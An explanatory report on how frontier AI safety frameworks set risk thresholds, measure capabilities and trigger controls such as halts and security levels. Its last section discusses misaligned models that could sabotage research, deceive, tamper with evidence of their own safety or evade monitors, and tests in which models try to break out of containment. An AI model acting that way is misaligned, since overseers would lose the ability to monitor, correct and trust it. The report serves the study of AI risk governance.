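# Threshold-Triggered Commitments in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks and Their External Verification

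## What a threshold-triggered commitment is and where it came from

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models, such as automated cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Most frameworks rest on threshold-triggered commitments, also called if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if this indicator reaches this level, this control must be in place". The company makes the promise before it has a model dangerous enough to trigger it, and publishes the promise.

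Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), for example, tracks three areas of AI ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. It defines two levels in each area, High and Critical. A model at the High level must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A model at the Critical level must also have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

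The two levels differ because they address different dangers. A High model makes known kinds of attack easier or more frequent, and that danger arises mostly once people outside the company can use it. A Critical model could enable an unprecedented kind of attack, so OpenAI also has to worry about thieves, its own staff, and a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions. All of these dangers can arise before release. The Critical rule stayed hypothetical until 1 September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed a model at that level for the first time, rating Astra Critical in cybersecurity.

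### The five links

A complete commitment of this kind has five links. In OpenAI's cybersecurity rule they are as follows.

1. The indicator is what the company measures. OpenAI runs automated tests whose results stand in for the ability to mount a cyberattack, and it can add slower work such as expert attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour.
2. The threshold is the level at which the promise takes effect. One route to High is a model that automates whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets. One route to Critical is a model that, without human help, finds and exploits previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems.
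3. The required control is the protection that must exist at that level. For High this means security around the model itself, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company.
4. The action if the control is missing is, at High, to withhold deployment. At Critical, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.
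5. The decision-maker is the person or body who applies the rule. At OpenAI an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates decides, and the board may reverse the decision.

No test directly measures the ability to break into "many hardened real-world critical systems", so OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance. These are test scores suggesting that a model may have reached the capability threshold. The advisory group then weighs the scores with all the other evidence, including how sound the tests were. A judgement by people inside the company therefore triggers the commitment, and an outsider who looks up the scores sees only part of the basis for it.

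### Risk tolerance, indicators and controls

"Sufficiently minimize" does not specify how much risk may remain. Older industries have terms for this, and *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies them to AI. Its main models for measuring risk are aviation and nuclear power, and it draws on banks and publicly listed companies for how a firm divides responsibility for that risk. Four of its terms recur throughout the literature on frameworks.

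- Risk tolerance is the most risk that society, or in practice the developer, is willing to accept. Campos and colleagues prefer to state it as a probability and a severity over a period of time, for instance less than a 1% chance per year of a given amount of damage.
- A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable signal that stands in for the level of a risk. A model's score on a set of hacking tasks is one.
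- A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable signal of how well a safeguard works, with a target that the safeguard has to meet. The number of successful attempts per month to trick a deployed model into giving forbidden help would serve.
- Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are counted.

KRIs and KCIs come in pairs. Campos and colleagues give an invented example: if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skill, the developer must keep the model at a stated level of security against theft, so that the chance of $500 million in economic damage stays below 1% per year. The score is the KRI threshold, the security level is the KCI threshold, and the limit on the chance of damage is the risk tolerance, and any two of these determine the third.

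For example, suppose that a model with no safeguards would create a 5% yearly chance of a particular disaster, and that the tolerance is 1%. The safeguards must then remove at least four fifths of the risk. If the next model would create a 10% chance, they must remove nine tenths. A developer whose best safeguards remove only four fifths would be left with a 2% risk, twice the tolerance, and would have to improve the safeguards or hold the model back. Campos and colleagues likewise conclude that a developer that cannot meet the control target must put development on hold until it can. They add that AI companies have few safeguards to choose from against the gravest risks, so in practice the main thing a developer can adjust is the model's capability.

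OpenAI's rule defines the severity of the harm it aims to prevent, but not how probable that harm may be. In civil aviation, by contrast, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires aircraft makers to show that catastrophic failures will occur less than once per billion flight hours, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Campos and colleagues found in early 2025 that no AI developer had stated an explicit risk tolerance of this kind. Developers set one implicitly through the safeguards they choose, and few outsiders can tell what it is. Risk could rise gradually with each model while every release looks acceptable compared with the last.

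The omission may reflect technical difficulty as well as evasiveness. Campos and colleagues concede that nobody can yet link test scores to real-world damage with much rigour, which is why their own worked example is fictional. Still, without a stated risk tolerance, an outsider can learn that OpenAI considers the residual risk small enough but has no figure to check that claim against.

### From one policy to twelve

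METR (formerly ARC Evals), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of threshold-triggered commitments in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy that September, calling it the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed in December with a version labelled "Beta". It tied stricter security to any model with a "high" or "critical" level of risk before mitigation, an early version of the later rule. Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024.

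What turned a habit of three companies into something like an industry norm was the AI summit that governments and companies held in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and in doing so agreed to publish frameworks of their own. The deadline was the next summit, in France in February 2025. The commitments run to eight numbered points, which Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, groups by subject:

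- Points I and II cover the identification of risks and the setting of thresholds. Signatories should set thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate.
- Points III to V cover safeguards, including what a company does when its safeguards fall short, and continued work on checking whether they are adequate.
- Points VI to VIII cover accountability. Under the last of them, signatories explain what part outsiders play, if any, in assessing the company's risks and its adherence to its own framework.

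The words "if any" mean that companies that signed in Seoul promised to describe outside scrutiny but did not promise to accept it.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Four more companies had joined the commitments by then, but six of the original sixteen are not on the list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

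Publication also tells a reader little about whether a framework contains all five links. METR recorded which elements it found in each document:

| Element | Frameworks that contain it (of 12) | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
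| Some form of accountability | 12 | none |

Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all of the first three elements. Cohere has none of them. When only a handful of frameworks existed, the Frontier Model Forum could describe a commitment to restrict development or deployment as present in all of them, but that stopped being true as more companies published. METR's count is generous because METR counts an element as present regardless of how firm the wording is.

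### Why companies commit in advance

A company has two reasons to write the rule down before a model is finished, rather than testing the finished model and then deciding what to do.

One reason to set thresholds in advance is that strong protection against theft takes a long time to build, and a company that starts on the day its model crosses a threshold will have a dangerous model without that protection. Campos and colleagues propose that developers do most of the work before the final training run: study how harm could occur, set their risk tolerance, and pair each risk threshold with a control target. Developers can also forecast which thresholds the next model will cross by using scaling laws, which are observed relationships between a model's size, computing power, and performance. They would then need the model itself only to take the measurements and to search for dangers nobody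 foresaw. Setting a standard well before launch also helps because people are under less commercial pressure to lower it then than in launch week.

OpenAI built some of this lead time into its thresholds for AI self-improvement, where it treats High partly as an early warning. By the time a model reaches High, meaning it works like a capable research assistant for every OpenAI researcher, the company wants to have made significant progress on the security and safety work that the Critical level will require.

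The other reason is accountability. If a company announces its standard after seeing the test results, nobody can tell whether it chose the standard to fit a decision it had already made. Employees, rivals and governments can compare a dated standard written beforehand with what the company later did. OpenAI says one purpose of its framework is to build trust with the public, governments and its peers.

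That second reason is in tension with the fact that companies keep rewriting these documents. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the best defence of the rewriting. It grants that early if-then commitments were often vague and thinly justified, but argues that this was the right way to begin. Nuclear regulators can quantify risk because they study a limited set of accidents, those that damage the reactor core. AI developers face a much wider and vaguer set of dangers from systems that do not yet exist, and they have no past incidents to count. Mature methods could take decades to develop, and Karnofsky finds it unrealistic to stop AI development for that long and unattractive to go without risk management until then. He proposes treating a framework like a "minimum viable product" in software, which a company releases once it is usable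 and revises as it finds problems. Google DeepMind similarly presented its 2024 framework as exploratory and likely to change a great deal.

On this view, critics who complain about a lack of rigour are focusing on the wrong thing. Karnofsky would rather they asked how often a company revises its framework, and whether it lists its open questions and eventually settles them. Campos and colleagues are less patient, objecting that the frameworks depart from established risk management without explaining why. Some frameworks lack a risk tolerance, and more iteration won't by itself produce one.

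Karnofsky's argument seems right about 2023 and 2024, when the models were still some way from the thresholds and a bad draft did little harm. It gets weaker as the models get closer. OpenAI took about sixteen months to move from its first version to its second, and another sixteen to announce a further rewrite. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that announcement on 18 August 2026, after the company had determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level. A rule that a company revises at that point is no longer quite a rule made in advance, though the revision may well improve it. Because revisions can also weaken a commitment, anyone checking whether a company kept one has to establish first which version was in force on the day in question.

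### Three questions for an outsider

A threshold-triggered commitment raises three easily confused questions: whether the model reached the threshold, whether the required control was in place, and whether the company acted as it had promised. The answers can differ. For example, a company may follow its rule exactly after a weak test that missed the danger. It may also measure the danger correctly, find its safeguards inadequate, and release the model anyway.

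The two questions also require different evidence. Checking whether a model has crossed the threshold takes access to the model and skill at drawing out its full ability. To check the control, an outsider would have to attack the safeguards and inspect security arrangements that the company has good reason to keep secret. OpenAI answered both questions itself for Astra, reporting that its tests and expert assessments put the model at Critical and that it believed the safeguards were sufficient for release.

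Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, three weeks before the company confirmed it. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards during development as soon as the company forecasts that a model will reach Critical. Whether OpenAI acted in time therefore depends on when its staff first made that forecast, and an outsider would need the company's internal records to find out.

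## How risk indicators and thresholds are defined and measured

Before anyone at OpenAI could forecast that Astra would reach the Critical level, someone had to define that level and choose the relevant tests. To write such definitions, AI companies start with a harm they fear and work back to something they can measure. Each step requires judgement, little of which is visible to a reader who sees only the final test score.

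### From a feared harm to a test score

Biological weapons make a good worked example. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI gets from the harm to the score roughly as follows.

1. It starts from a harm: people with no state behind them carry out a mass attack with a known biological or chemical agent.
2. It builds a threat model, which is an account of how someone could get from the intention to the harm. OpenAI's tests divide the path into five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent.
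3. It names the ability that would remove an obstacle on that path. Novices lack expertise, so the High threshold is a model that gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with a basic technical background. Counterfactual here means beyond what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.
4. It tests for that ability. Domain experts write questions covering the five stages, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. Other tests measure whether the model can work directly with tools, for instance to order materials online.
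5. It sets the indicative threshold, a score on those tests, in advance.

Scores on a set of questions don't reliably show whether a model could help someone carry out an attack. A model might answer every troubleshooting question correctly and still fail to make a novice competent in the laboratory. It might also score badly but help in some way that nobody thought to test. OpenAI therefore keeps "deep dives" in reserve, including laboratory studies and assessments by outside evaluators, to check whether the automated scores reflect the model's actual capabilities.

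Companies also use threat modelling to decide which dangers get a threshold. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A real danger can fail the measurability criterion. OpenAI researches nuclear weapons but does not track them, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. It dropped persuasion in April 2025 because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. By contrast, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, has a threshold for "harmful manipulation", though the company calls it exploratory. The absence of a threshold is therefore not evidence that a company's models lack the ability.

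Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its staff list the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then work out the minimal set of abilities a model would need for each. Google DeepMind treats a model below all the levels as posing an acceptable risk, because a model that lacks the necessary abilities cannot take any of these paths. This reasoning holds only if the list of paths has no important gaps, the abilities are in fact necessary, and the tests would have found them if they were present. By describing the paths as "foreseeable", Google DeepMind implicitly acknowledges that the list may have gaps.

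### Risk, capability and score

A company can place its threshold at different points along this chain. It can limit the risk itself (for example, to a 1% yearly chance of a given disaster), what the model can do, or the model's benchmark score.

The case for a risk threshold is that risk is what everyone cares about. A risk estimate accounts for safeguards, the number of users and the strength of society's defences, and it lets a company compare a cyber danger with a biological one. But nobody can yet calculate that risk with much rigour, as Campos and colleagues concede.

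Most companies define their thresholds by capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) defends this choice as a compromise, on the grounds that capability is a less direct measure than risk but easier to establish, and a better proxy for risk than the amount of computing power used in training. The brief comes from the developers' own industry body, which was unlikely to criticize its members' usual method, but the argument is fair. The drawback is vague language, since someone has to decide what counts as "meaningful" assistance, or how many systems are "many".

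A score threshold avoids that, because anyone with the model and the test can run it and compare the result with the published number. But tests become less useful over time. When OpenAI assessed Astra, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score gives only a lower bound on a model's ability. OpenAI was also concerned about contamination, the possibility that the model had seen the test material during training. It therefore built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws and had experts test the model against a hardened browser and operating system. Because OpenAI's threshold described an ability rather than an ExploitBench score, it could replace the test without rewriting the threshold. However, an outsider cannot determine whether a model has crossed such a threshold by looking up one number.

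In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a different kind of score. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November, recommends perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for thresholds that all developers would share. The proposal builds on a 22 November essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words (or word fragments) that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

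perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, the same as if it picked at random from ten words. If that probability rises to one in five, perplexity falls to 5, so lower perplexity is better.

Perplexity is attractive because it is a single continuous number that applies to language models in general, but it is not based on a threat model. A low value indicates that a model predicts text well, but it does not show whether the model can build a weapon or break into a power grid. This is presumably why OpenAI also asks for other evaluations. It suggests that passing the first shared threshold should depend on whether developers can still monitor the model.

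InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, also describes practical problems. It reports that Pachocki acknowledges that different laboratories' values are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. It adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values because they come from the company's internal code. This removes most of the intended advantage of a score threshold.

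### What the current versions say

OpenAI had apparently not published the promised rewrite of its framework by early December 2026, so version 2 is still the text to read. OpenAI also wrote a *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit Californian and European law. This second document has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, which the older framework does not track under those names. But when OpenAI published the second document in May, it described the older framework as still the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

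Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) stands at version 3.4, effective 8 July. The table sets its thresholds beside those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Ability | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | High: meaningful help for novices in creating known threats | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making and using weapons with potential for catastrophic damage | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
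| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle of a threat without people | Stands in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit | No separate level |
| Cyberattack | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without people, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | No separate threshold | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
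| AI research | Critical: a superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generational improvement in one fifth of the 2024 time | Replaces all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the rate of AI progress | Substantially accelerates progress beyond historical rates, or fully automates any Google team working on AI capabilities at comparable cost |

Google DeepMind's levels for weapons and cyberattacks are effectively risk thresholds, although they look like capability thresholds. To decide whether a model adds expected harm at severe scale, the company's staff must estimate how many attackers would use the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. The framework gives no number for any of these. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the framework, welcomes the new "tracked" levels, which apply to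 significant but less than severe harm. It also faults the company for relying on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders, a criticism supported by the wording of the weapons and cyberattack levels.

OpenAI's cyber thresholds are more concrete but have still drawn criticism. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the High level is vague and puts too much weight on automation, since a model could make human hackers far more dangerous well before it automated their work. This is an objection to the threat model. OpenAI started from attacks that need no skilled people, so its threshold may miss attacks by skilled people who have a very good assistant. The commentary also called the Critical level "extremely high", but OpenAI judged that a model had reached that level less than seventeen months after publishing it.

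Anthropic defines its terms the most precisely. In its threshold for novel weapons, a well-resourced team means something like a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading institutions, the relevant experts number perhaps a few hundred worldwide, and the feared event is at least as bad as COVID-19. The company revised this threshold in May 2026 to fit the threat model better, according to the policy's public changelog (Anthropic, 2026). However, the policy does not specify the indicator. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give specific advance detail on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so readers know little about what result would trigger the rule.

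How much a model helps an attacker can only be measured against a baseline. OpenAI compares with the tools of 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, with the best AI models of 2023. All three baselines are fixed, which they need to be because small increases in risk can accumulate. If each new model made an attack 20% more likely to succeed than the one before, ten models would raise the chance of success by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about six. A company that compared each model only with its predecessor would see a 20% increase each time and might never notice that a threshold had been crossed.

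Meta begins with catastrophic outcomes, writes threat scenarios that could lead to each, and assesses how far a model would help attackers, distinguishing high-skill from low-skill ones. In Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, the threshold depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. A model that only matched a rival's would arguably never do that, however dangerous both were. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, which Meta announced on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, replaces the phrase with "substantially contribute". This lowers the threshold, so more models should cross it, which makes the framework stricter on at least this point.

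### Doubling the rate of progress

The thresholds for AI research are the most quantitative. Either of two conditions meets Anthropic's threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as a rate that is both double what it would otherwise expect and double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

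Doubling the rate means achieving in one year what would normally take two. Anthropic's own example starts from a baseline in which developers use 3 times as much computing power each year and also make their methods 3 times as efficient. The two multiply:

3 × 3 = 9x "effective scaleup" per year.

Scaleup compounds, so doubling a rate of 9x per year means fitting two years of scaleup into one, which is about 9 × 9 = 81x. A scaleup of 18x in a year is only about 1.3 times the normal rate (ln 18 / ln 9).

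The threshold is also harder to reach than the word "double" suggests. Suppose AI speeds up the search for better methods while the supply of chips keeps growing at 3x a year. To reach 81x, efficiency would have to improve by 27x in the year instead of 3x, which is three years of normal efficiency gains in one (3 × 3 × 3). If AI only doubled the pace of efficiency research, to 9x a year, the total would be 27x, which is one and a half times the normal rate and short of the threshold. Anthropic cautions in the same footnote that doubling researchers' productivity need not double progress. The distinction had already confused readers of version 3.0, which described the threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, and Anthropic clarified it in version 3.1 that April.

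OpenAI's rule is similar to Anthropic's but requires a much larger speedup. Its Critical level for self-improvement includes a model that causes a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. On Anthropic's illustrative baseline of 9x a year, a fivefold speedup would be 9⁵, or roughly 59,000x a year. This comparison is rough because the two companies measure different things against different years.

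OpenAI also requires the faster pace to last for several months, and rightly labels this a lagging indicator. At four weeks per generation, a company that waited three months to confirm the pace would have trained about three new generations by then. The leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", would give earlier warning but has no numerical threshold.

To apply its rule, Anthropic needs a measure of overall AI ability that stays comparable across many generations of models. It also needs a record of how fast that measure rose before AI contributed much to research, and figures for its own growth in computing power and efficiency. Finally, it needs a way to tell why progress sped up, because the rule counts only acceleration that AI could plausibly have caused, as opposed to more staff or chips. Identifying the cause is difficult even with internal access, since the company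 would have to estimate how fast its researchers would have worked without AI.

Outsiders have only a fraction of this information. They can run public benchmarks on released models and plot the scores against release dates, but they cannot do so for models that Anthropic keeps for internal use, which are the ones that would be speeding up its research. They are also unlikely to get the computing figures, because the policy forbids even external reviewers to disclose a model's architecture, cost or size. Anthropic must obtain an external review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if it concludes that a model in the report has crossed this threshold. Otherwise, including when Anthropic finds that no model has crossed the threshold, the policy requires an external review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that the company briefs regularly on its risk assessments, asks for one, and that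 review may be private.

Google DeepMind gives a reasonable argument for relying on inside information about AI research capabilities. For misuse, the company has to test conservatively because other people may work harder than it does to draw dangerous abilities out of a model. For AI research, it does not expect any outside group to put in much more effort than it does itself, so it may consult its own record of how much its models have sped up its work. That record is probably better evidence than any benchmark, but only Google holds it.

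### Safety margins and the time between tests

A test measures what a model can do only at the time of testing. By the next test, the model may have had more training, or users may have found better tools to run it with. Companies therefore try to set the threshold for action below the dangerous level, and the gap between the two is the safety margin.

The required safety margin below a capability threshold depends on how fast capability grows and how long the company waits between tests. If capability doubles every D months and tests are T months apart, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) between tests. For example, if capability doubles every four months, it grows by 2^(3/4), or about 1.7x, over three months and by 2^(6/4), or about 2.8x, over six months.

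If the dangerous level is 100 on some scale and the alarm is set at 50, the margin is 2x. Suppose a model scores 49, which doesn't set off the alarm. If it is tested again three months later, it scores about 82, and the alarm goes off while the model is still below the dangerous level. If the next test comes after six months instead, the model scores about 139. It passed 100 shortly after the fourth month and spent nearly two months above the dangerous level without anyone knowing. This can happen whenever the score grows between tests by a larger factor than the margin.

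Even the three-month schedule may be too slow, because safeguards take time to build. If the company needs another three months after the alarm to build them, the model will have reached 139 by the time they are ready. The margin has to cover both the wait for the test and the wait for the safeguards, which in this example means 2.8x.

Anthropic's experience suggests that testing models against thresholds is hard in practice. Its first policy, of September 2023, called for tests every three months and a 6x "scaling buffer". In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain "were not explicitly designed" to establish that buffer. Its methods could not predict buffers with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were then rising smoothly with scale, but said it might need proper predictions later. It also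 disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late.

The company then lengthened the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush the work of drawing out a model's full ability. A careful test twice a year may well be better than a hurried one every quarter, but the longer interval requires a larger margin. At a four-month doubling time, a company that moves from three months to six needs a margin 1.7 times as large to keep the same protection.

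If the old buffer is read as 6x of effective scaleup, it covers six months of a model's growth at the baseline rate of 9x a year, which is 3x, but not at the doubled rate of 81x a year, which is 9x. The buffer would therefore fail during the acceleration that the AI research threshold is meant to detect.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For internal models, it promises this analysis within 30 days of determining that a model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Tying the analysis to new models makes more sense than relying on the calendar alone. However, the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, so a late determination delays the analysis.

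OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment. It also tests a checkpoint during training if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

Google DeepMind has built the margin into its procedure most explicitly. It runs "early warning evaluations" and sets an "alert threshold" for each Critical Capability Level, designed to be triggered if a model might reach the level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the threshold. It may also move the threshold in the other direction when a model has reached it but staff judge that the model is still far from the dangerous level and the risk is acceptable. Because the framework doesn't specify the size of the buffer, an outsider cannot tell whether such a change corrects a badly placed threshold or loosens a sound one for convenience. This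 already matters in practice, since Gemini 3.1 Pro has reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party record of Google's disclosure.

### "Cannot rule out"

Tests are better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a hardened system clearly can do so, but a model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have used the wrong tools or given up too early. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A company then has to decide what to do with a model that has neither clearly crossed a threshold nor clearly stayed below it.

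A company can apply stricter safeguards only when the evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold, or it can apply them unless the evidence shows that the model has not. Companies express the second rule as "we cannot rule out". It puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the model is safe, so the stricter safeguards apply when the evidence is inconclusive.

OpenAI applied the cautious rule to Astra in August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced, based on a few days of evaluations, that the company could not rule out the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, which might delay the release. If OpenAI had waited for a firm finding, it would not have had this reason to slow down until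 three or more weeks later.

The frameworks themselves are less consistent. Google DeepMind writes the cautious rule into one of its tracked levels, which a model reaches when the company "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. For its other levels, the company must find that the model has reached them, and it relies on alert thresholds for caution. Anthropic's research threshold combines the two standards. The company must observe or expect a doubled rate of progress, but it need only find it plausible that AI caused the doubling. OpenAI's version 2 lets its advisory group conclude that a model is below a threshold if the automated scores stayed under their indicative levels, which is a weaker standard than proof.

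Which rule is better depends on the costs of being wrong. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed, F the cost of restricting a safe model, and M the cost of failing to restrict a dangerous one. Restricting is the better bet when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, that is, when p > F / (F + M).

Suppose, hypothetically, that a false alarm costs $1 billion in delay and a missed crossing creates a 10% chance of a $200 billion disaster, so M is $20 billion. The company should then restrict the model once p exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. If the chance of disaster is only 1%, M falls to $2 billion and the cutoff for p rises to 33%. The case for caution is strong when the harm is large and reasonably likely to follow a missed crossing, but the right degree of caution depends on that likelihood, which nobody can estimate well.

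A company also has a conflict of interest when it sets F and M. A false alarm mostly harms the company, which loses sales and falls behind rivals, while a missed crossing mostly harms other people. A company that counts only its own losses will set F too high relative to M and wait for too much evidence.

The cautious rule faces a serious objection. Taken literally, "cannot rule out" covers any probability above zero, and a company can never rule anything out completely. In practice, its staff must treat some level of doubt as small enough to ignore, but none of the frameworks discussed here states that level. The problem gets worse as models improve and old tests can no longer be used to distinguish between them. If a company cannot rule out danger in any of its new models, the phrase doesn't help distinguish between them either, and staff who have sat through several needless delays may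 start looking for reasons to discount the case for another.

Anthropic faced a version of this difficulty in early 2026. Its policy at the time required it to make a documented case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models once a model crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4. In February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published the one for Opus 4.6. A report is far less burdensome than a halt, so F is small and even a modest probability justifies writing one. This reasoning does not apply to controls that would delay a company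 by months, and the company still has to decide how much doubt should trigger those.

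## Required controls, halts and the exceptions to them

Three kinds of controls can delay a company for months: security that keeps thieves from copying the model, safeguards that keep customers from getting dangerous help from it, and evidence that it will not cause serious harm on its own initiative. A company needs all three because a thief can run a stolen model without the safeguards, and neither security nor safeguards on use protect staff from a model that sabotages their work.

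### What a threshold can demand

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model if they have enough hardware. AI companies often describe their defences against such theft using a scale from RAND, an American research institute. The scale runs from SL1 to SL5, according to which attackers the defences should stop. SL5 defences should stop top-priority operations by the most capable hacking institutions in the world. RAND considers SL5 "currently not possible", as Anthropic pointed out in February 2026, and thinks that reaching it will probably take help from national security agencies.

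In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 security for any developer whose model can replace the scarce experts in novel weapons or can automate AI research. The right level depends on which capable attackers remain outside a credible safety regime, since developers inside one would not have to guard against theft by each other.

Anthropic has held itself to a lower standard so far. Its policy used to sort protections into AI Safety Levels, and in May 2025 it activated the third, ASL-3, mainly to guard against people with modest resources seeking chemical or biological weapons. In October 2024 Anthropic had published its plans for ASL-3, which it labelled non-binding. Under those plans, more than one person would have to approve access to the model weights, staff computers would run only approved software, and fake weights would serve as bait for intruders.

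Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 in the same month that it activated it, excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. It reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a widely shared jailbreak (a trick for evading the safeguards) than through theft. That is a fair argument about amateur weapon-makers, but it means that the term "ASL-3 security" does not imply protection against a skilled employee who wants to steal the model.

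Anthropic's 2024 plans had four layers of safeguards on use. Anthropic would first decide how far to trust each customer. Classifiers, which are models trained to spot dangerous content, would read each request and the answer as it appeared, and could intervene before the user saw all of it. In a slower system, a cheap model would pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Finally, a rapid-response procedure would patch jailbreaks that got through. Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it built for ASL-3.

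Evidence about the model itself is the hardest of the three to specify. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Early on, developers can argue that the model is not good enough at deception to do this unnoticed. Once that stops being true, they have to show that the model lacks the inclination, or that monitoring and code review would catch the sabotage. The evidence becomes less trustworthy as models improve, because AI systems that do much of a company's research also produce much of the evidence about their own safety. At that point, Anthropic wants analysts to consider whether a model has tampered with the evidence.

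OpenAI faces the same difficulty with monitoring. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) describes how the company measures whether a monitor can reliably detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, which is easier when the model writes down its intention to cheat. But OpenAI also treats the ability to evade such monitoring as a sign that a model has reached the second of its three tiers for loss of control, so monitoring becomes less reliable as a model approaches the level at which the company most needs it. During training, OpenAI therefore relies more on containment. It cuts frontier training off from the live internet and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

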